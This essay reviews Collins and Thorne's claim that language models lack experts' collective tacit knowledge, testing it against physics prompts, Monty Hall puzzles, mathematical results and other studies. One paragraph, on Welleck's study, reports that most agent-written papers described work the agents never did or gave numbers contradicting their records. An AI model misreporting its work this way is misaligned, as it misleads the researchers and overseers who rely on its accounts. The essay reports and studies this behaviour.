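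The paper adds schooling to the list of things language models lack. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), Collins and his co-authors believe that people develop a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, learning to judge whether a source is reliable, whether they have enough evidence, and when to admit that they are unsure. Language models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a sound basis. The university adds that none of this makes the models less useful.

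Collins and colleagues illustrate this with a test in which Collins asked a set of language models to write up, for a physics journal, a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. LIGO had supposedly detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system, because the waves would have had too low a frequency.

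The models could have caught both errors using published physics, so a missing education in physicists' conversation does not explain them very well. Textbooks give the limit on neutron stars. They also give a formula for the frequency of the waves at the last stable orbit, roughly 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. For this system the formula gives about 4 hertz, and LIGO's detectors work only above about 10. The models seem to have gone along with the request instead of checking it, which fits the idea of a response imperative.

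But the way developers train models may explain this habit without reference to a missing childhood. If the people ranking answers prefer confident ones, or a test gives no marks for "I don't know", training will encourage guessing. Students guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason, so classrooms can teach guessing as well as the sensibility that Collins and his colleagues have in mind. Developers could reduce the habit by changing what they reward.

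### A paper from "planet Clapham"

Collins has better evidence of what written sources leave out from a survey he carried out in late 2010 and reported in *Rejecting knowledge claims*. A physicist at an established university, whom he calls John Clapham, had sent him a published paper arguing that the main gravitational-wave detectors could never work. The detectors compare laser beams that travel through a vacuum. Clapham claimed there would be no effect to measure unless the light passed through a dielectric, an electrically insulating material such as glass.

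Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asked how they would treat it if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further, though not because it was poorly presented. One of them wrote, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

Collins used the physicists' replies and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The first, which he supplied himself, is that a physicist's training directs attention to some journals and away from others. The rest came from the physicists. Eight of the ten had not heard of the journal, and nine had not heard of Clapham, who seemed to have achieved little. Several noticed that he mostly cited himself and a few papers in the same obscure journals, and one called it a paper from "planet [Clapham]". One thought the style of the abstract "completely nutty". The paper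 also challenged relativity, and physicists had been ignoring such challenges for decades because they considered them past their "sell-by date". Only one respondent, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss the paper on technical grounds alone, and he was relying on old calculations whose assumptions Clapham disputed. Collins takes no position on whether Clapham's physics is wrong.

Much of this looks like information anyone could find, and some of the physicists did look Clapham up on the web. Collins argues that the information is of little use to someone who does not know what to expect. He had never heard of the journal either, but could not tell whether he should have. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". Counting self-citations would not be a safe rule, because Collins cites himself about as often as Clapham does,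 as one respondent pointed out.

Collins and Thorne apply the survey to language models, arguing that scientists acquire this sort of judgement mainly through spoken discussion in small groups of experts who trust one another and control who may join. Experts discuss a new idea in these groups before much is written about it. The written record is also a poor guide to what experts take seriously, since scientists hardly ever cite most published work. Language models have not had access to these discussions, partly because they have made little use of speech and partly because experts do not include them in their meetings.

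Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach the physicists' verdict in a different way, because its training text may contain few approving references to fringe journals. They object that a statistical filter would exclude every radical idea from the start. But the physicists' method runs the same risk. They rejected Clapham without studying his argument, and two acknowledged that they might be missing a great insight. Physicists sometimes consider a strange idea if it comes from a respected colleague, as they did with some of Weber's, but published text also contains evidence of reputations. The survey covered only people, so it shows how physicists choose what to read, but not that a model would choose worse.

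### Agents in the room

Collins and Thorne agree that a model that could listen to experts might learn more of their tacit knowledge, but they call this "a dangerous development". Scientific groups control who takes part in their discussions, and if developers fed models a constant stream of everyone's speech, nobody could filter it. This is a reason not to train models on all the world's conversation, but it applies less to placing one model in one group of experts.

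Collins and Thorne also imagine a model that joins the gravitational-wave physicists and learns from their talk, as Collins did over 45 years. It would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, they say, so it would need "structured exposure" to the different levels of society instead of a haphazard mixture. But they add that Collins lacks this apprenticeship too, and he has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an Imitation Game. A model that did as well as he did would meet the standard he set for interactional expertise.

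The remaining obstacles concern access and training, and none is a barrier in principle. Engineers can choose the order of a model's training material, and experts can choose whom to admit. Collins and Thorne look forward to raising models in different ways, as experiments that would be unethical with children. In 2010 Collins said that nobody could foresee how a machine would acquire collective knowledge. He and Thorne now sketch a possible route, but they do not say it would work, and they describe their arguments as "not proof against tomorrow's unforeseeable developments".

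Some groups have already begun to include models in their conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI agent for the workplace messaging service Slack. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*, reports that it follows conversations, learns about the company and points out developments without being asked. Two months later Slack introduced channels in which a whole team can watch and direct coding agents, according to Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of spoken discussion if the people involved already know one another face to face. By that standard, a busy channel among colleagues carries some of the talk that models supposedly cannot access.

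Text does not contain all of scientists' tacit knowledge. Physicists at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, use electronic logbooks to record results, hypotheses and shift summaries. *eLog analysis for accelerators* (2025) describes a project to make these logbooks searchable with a language model. The entries are fragmentary, and many are unexplained screenshots that other researchers find hard to understand. If trained scientists have trouble following their colleagues' notes without having been there, a model with access only to the notes probably will too.

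Agents are also used in Collins's own field. In *RIFT for the O4 era* (2026), a paper on software for analysing gravitational-wave signals, the physicists say they directed language-model agents in a role "qualitatively equivalent to that of research staff". The agents carried out calculations, reported their findings and wrote first drafts of many sections. This is evidence against the claim that models are shut out of expert groups. It is weaker evidence that they acquire the group's judgement, because the physicists assigned the work and so decided what was worth doing.

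Clapham's paper suggests a way to test this. Researchers could show new papers of the same kind to an agent that had spent a year in a collaboration's channels and meetings, to an identical model that had not, and to the physicists. If only the first agent agreed with the physicists about what to ignore, Collins would be right about the value of the physicists' talk, and a machine would have learned from it. If both models agreed with the physicists, machines would not need the talk for this purpose.

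## Tests of the argument and replies to it

Collins and Thorne base a strong claim on what they think language models lack: "LLMs seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer". On their view, a new model can answer a question that an older one got wrong only because people have since written about it or developers have added the answer by hand. The new model should still fail on a question nobody has written about. They are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they allow that better design and training also improve models. The strong claim is easier to test, and they tested it with a puzzle about goats.

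### Goats after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. If the car is behind A (probability 1/3), the host opens C half the time, so the probability of both is 1/6. If the car is behind B (also 1/3), the host has to open C, so the probability of both is 1/3. B is therefore twice as likely as A to hide the car, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

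In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. About a year later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version online and that ChatGPT had been trained on the discussion. Collins then tried a version with opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is awkward for the bold version of the argument, because it seems unlikely that anyone had written about that case.

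In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the same game. All 20 advised switching to win the car, and the few that mentioned the apocalypse did so only in passing or said it made no difference. They also put the question to 14 people and kept ten of the replies. All ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay, since box A has a 2/3 chance of holding one. One person gave a better answer, which was to ask for the open box, since it certainly held a goat. Two others wrongly put the odds at 50:50.

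The test used one prompt on models that are now old. Six of the 20 models came from OpenAI and four from Google, so they are not 20 independent trials. The results exclude four people, two who gave no reasons and two who got stuck disputing the original solution. Even if all four had missed the point, the score would still be ten out of 14 for people against none out of 20 for models.

A bigger problem is that the people had just heard the original puzzle and its solution explained before they saw the version with an apocalypse. Anyone in that position will wonder why the apocalypse was added. The models apparently saw only the second version. Collins could reply that working out why somebody is asking a question is the social skill at issue, but then the models should have had the same chance to show it.

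### Too little writing, or too much?

The models had presumably been trained on plenty of text about goats' milk and petrol shortages, so they probably had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Collins and Thorne describe this kind of failure as overshadowing, in which a familiar answer crowds out the details of a prompt. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand. When asked about a dead cat shut in a box with a radioactive isotope, GPT-4o gave a 50% chance that the cat was alive, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat. When asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, it had the farmer going back and forth, as in the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

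Collins and Thorne remark that one could also describe the apocalypse result as overshadowing. This concedes more than they seem to notice, because their main explanation is that people had written too little about the question, whereas overshadowing means that people had written too much about a similar one. More human discussion could fix that, but a model might also avoid the mistake by checking its first answer.

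*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) comes close to rerunning the experiment on newer models. In one of its puzzles, the contestant wants a particular "golden sheep", which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens, at random, one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant first picked the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car (also 1/3), the host would reveal the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives this case a probability of 1/6. The contestant cannot have picked the ordinary sheep. Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, but several models gave switching as the answer. Overshadowing can explain this error, but ignorance of human values cannot, because the prompt includes what the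 contestant wants.

Across eight pairs of models, accuracy averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive puzzles. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the puzzles, with 84%. When Avena and colleagues disguised well-known paradoxes, performance fell by more than 20%, which supports Collins and Thorne's view that models rely on familiar wording. But each pair had one version that reasons step by step and one that does not, and the reasoning versions generally did much better on the puzzles, even though human writing had not changed between the two.

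Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because their paper will have put it into circulation. People who think models are getting better at reasoning expect the same, so a success would favour neither explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by writing a batch of similar puzzles, publishing half of them, and giving the whole batch to successive models. If Collins and Thorne are right, the models will improve only on the published half. Researchers could also give the apocalypse puzzle to a strong model whose training text ended before the paper appeared.

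### Problems without published answers

Mathematics offers a much larger test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading models because they could not reliably multiply. Written knowledge about multiplication has not changed since then. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

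By 6 October, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most are general proofs.

An open problem has no published answer for a model to absorb, but Collins and Thorne could say that one with a large literature is still a familiar kind of question. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometrical space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". His example fits both sides of the argument, because the trick came from human writing but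 nobody had written down that it would work on those problems.

The literature helps even less with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules players have to work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Developers may well have trained the model on similar games, but that would be an improvement in training, which the bold version of the argument leaves out.

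### Is mathematics hypernormal?

Collins and Thorne can reply with their idea of a hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedures and assumptions by the time they finish a PhD that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They say such work takes time and resources but does not require creativity or persuading anyone, so machines that master games with fixed rules could contribute to it. Collins had published the idea with other colleagues in 2023, so it was not invented for this reply. It also fits mathematics in one respect, because the rules of proof are fixed, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

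But mathematicians can agree on what counts as a proof without knowing how to find one. They had the rules and more than 150 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they lacked an idea. Sauer calls the solutions that used his trick "deeply creative". So either mathematics is not hypernormal, or hypernormal work can take a great deal of creativity and machines can supply it. In either case, Collins and Thorne have to withdraw their statement that models are at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought.

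The reply therefore narrows the claim to fields in which only a group's judgement settles whether an answer is good. This version is closer to Collins's original argument about collective knowledge than the bold one was, but it remains testable only if he says in advance which fields it covers.

Mathematics has a collective side too. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) call an AI proof "rootless" when no human has a working feel for it. They cite Terence Tao's observation that people who prompt such proofs often cannot answer questions about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. The paper also promotes their own memory hardware. Collins would recognise the problem, though it lies in the mathematicians' understanding and the proofs are still correct.

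### Work that only people can mark

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and the graders may have favoured their own approach.

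For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on research directions that scientists at American national laboratories had proposed but not published. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, but 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. People can learn that this is wrong without spending years among plasma physicists. Another possible, more ordinary explanation for the chasm is that developers can train a model more easily when a program can mark its answers. If that fully explains it, models should improve once developers train them on examples of human judgement.

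Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. As Collins would expect, the models did worst in fields with many competing approaches, where interpretation depends on context. General-purpose models also predicted the ratings poorly, but a fairly small model trained on the ratings beat the best general-purpose model by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

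Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried something similar with 2.8 million texts, including academic papers, jokes and computer code, and records of which ones people had accepted, voted for or given prizes. One model scored the texts against a long list of stated criteria, and another was trained directly on the texts and outcomes. The second predicted people's choices better in nearly every task. When the two disagreed about which academic paper had been cited more, the second was right 4.4 times as often as the first. The gap tended to be wider where more people had taken part in the judgement. Spangher and colleagues link this pattern to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but do not claim to have shown that they measured it.

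If it is, the result supports Collins's view that groups have standards nobody can fully write down. But it also counts against him, because it suggests that a machine can learn part of those standards from a record of past decisions, without any contact with the group. The machine would still have to keep up as the standards changed.

### Explaining the experts

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used GPT-4o to put expert judgement into words. They gave it 320 short conversations in which a child makes a mistake in arithmetic, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. GPT-4o then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step account that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

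In the first of two studies, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes. Its replies scored 0.25 points higher out of ten when it followed the steps from the conversations than when it followed the experts' account. In the second, 456 people with no experience of teaching maths read one set of advice or none, then wrote replies. The table shows how far their replies fell short of those experts wrote to the same mistakes.

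| Advice the novices received | Number of novices | Average shortfall, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The advice in the last row helped novices significantly more than any other. But GPT-4o also marked the replies, after its marking was checked against human tutors on 40 replies. The advantage over the experts' account was in how caring the replies sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's steps included acknowledging the child's effort and finishing with encouragement, while the experts had listed encouragement as one option among many.

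In Collins's terms this is mostly relational knowledge, since the novices could use it once GPT-4o had put it into words. The study suggests that a machine can help to make such knowledge explicit. The novices still had to supply the collective part. The advice "Acknowledge the student's effort" doesn't specify when praise will sound false to a nine-year-old, but adults who grew up among children and teachers have some idea. In the first study, though, GPT-4o had to supply that part itself, and its replies scored nearly 0.7 points higher than the experts', although GPT-4o did the marking.

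### Passing a Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, introverted character, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

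The judges knew they were taking part in a test and could ask anything, as Collins requires. But they were students and paid online participants, they had only five minutes, and many of them made small talk. Later in 2025, Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria reported in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* that an off-the-shelf model could pass a simple test but fail a more demanding one. Collins's demand for long tests and skilled judges is therefore reasonable, but the models tested are well behind those of late 2026. A better test would repeat his Imitation Game on gravitational waves with a current model in his place. It would need new questions that depend on what specialists think this year, like the one about underground detectors that caught Collins out.

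### Knowledge inside the model

The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that Martin Davies defined in 1990, which depends on how a system works internally. Suppose two people understand all 100 sentences that combine ten names with ten predicates. One has learned each sentence separately. The other has a single internal state for each word and uses it in every sentence where the word occurs, so forgetting one name would stop them understanding ten sentences. By this definition, only the second person has tacit knowledge of what the words mean, because each word's state is a common cause of their understanding all the sentences that contain it. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this standard, but Budding argues that parts of language models do.

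Budding and Collins disagree about whether a machine can know anything, since Collins reserves knowledge for people. Otherwise, they mostly address different questions. A model could have exactly the structure Davies describes, and so have tacit knowledge in his sense, but still apply a rule of etiquette that everyone else dropped ten years ago. It would then lack the collective knowledge that Collins cares about. But Budding's argument counts against the bold version of Collins and Thorne's claim, because a model that uses one internal state across many sentences has a way to deal with sentences nobody has written.

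Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans are much closer to Collins. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned. Like Collins and Thorne, they attribute the intelligence to humans. They disagree with Collins's repeated comparison of models with people, because if a model is more like a library than a person, it makes little sense to object that it had no upbringing. The comparison with markets may also explain the mathematical results better than Collins and Thorne's comparison with a very good librarian, since a market price depends entirely on what buyers and sellers do, yet they can learn something from it that none of them knew.
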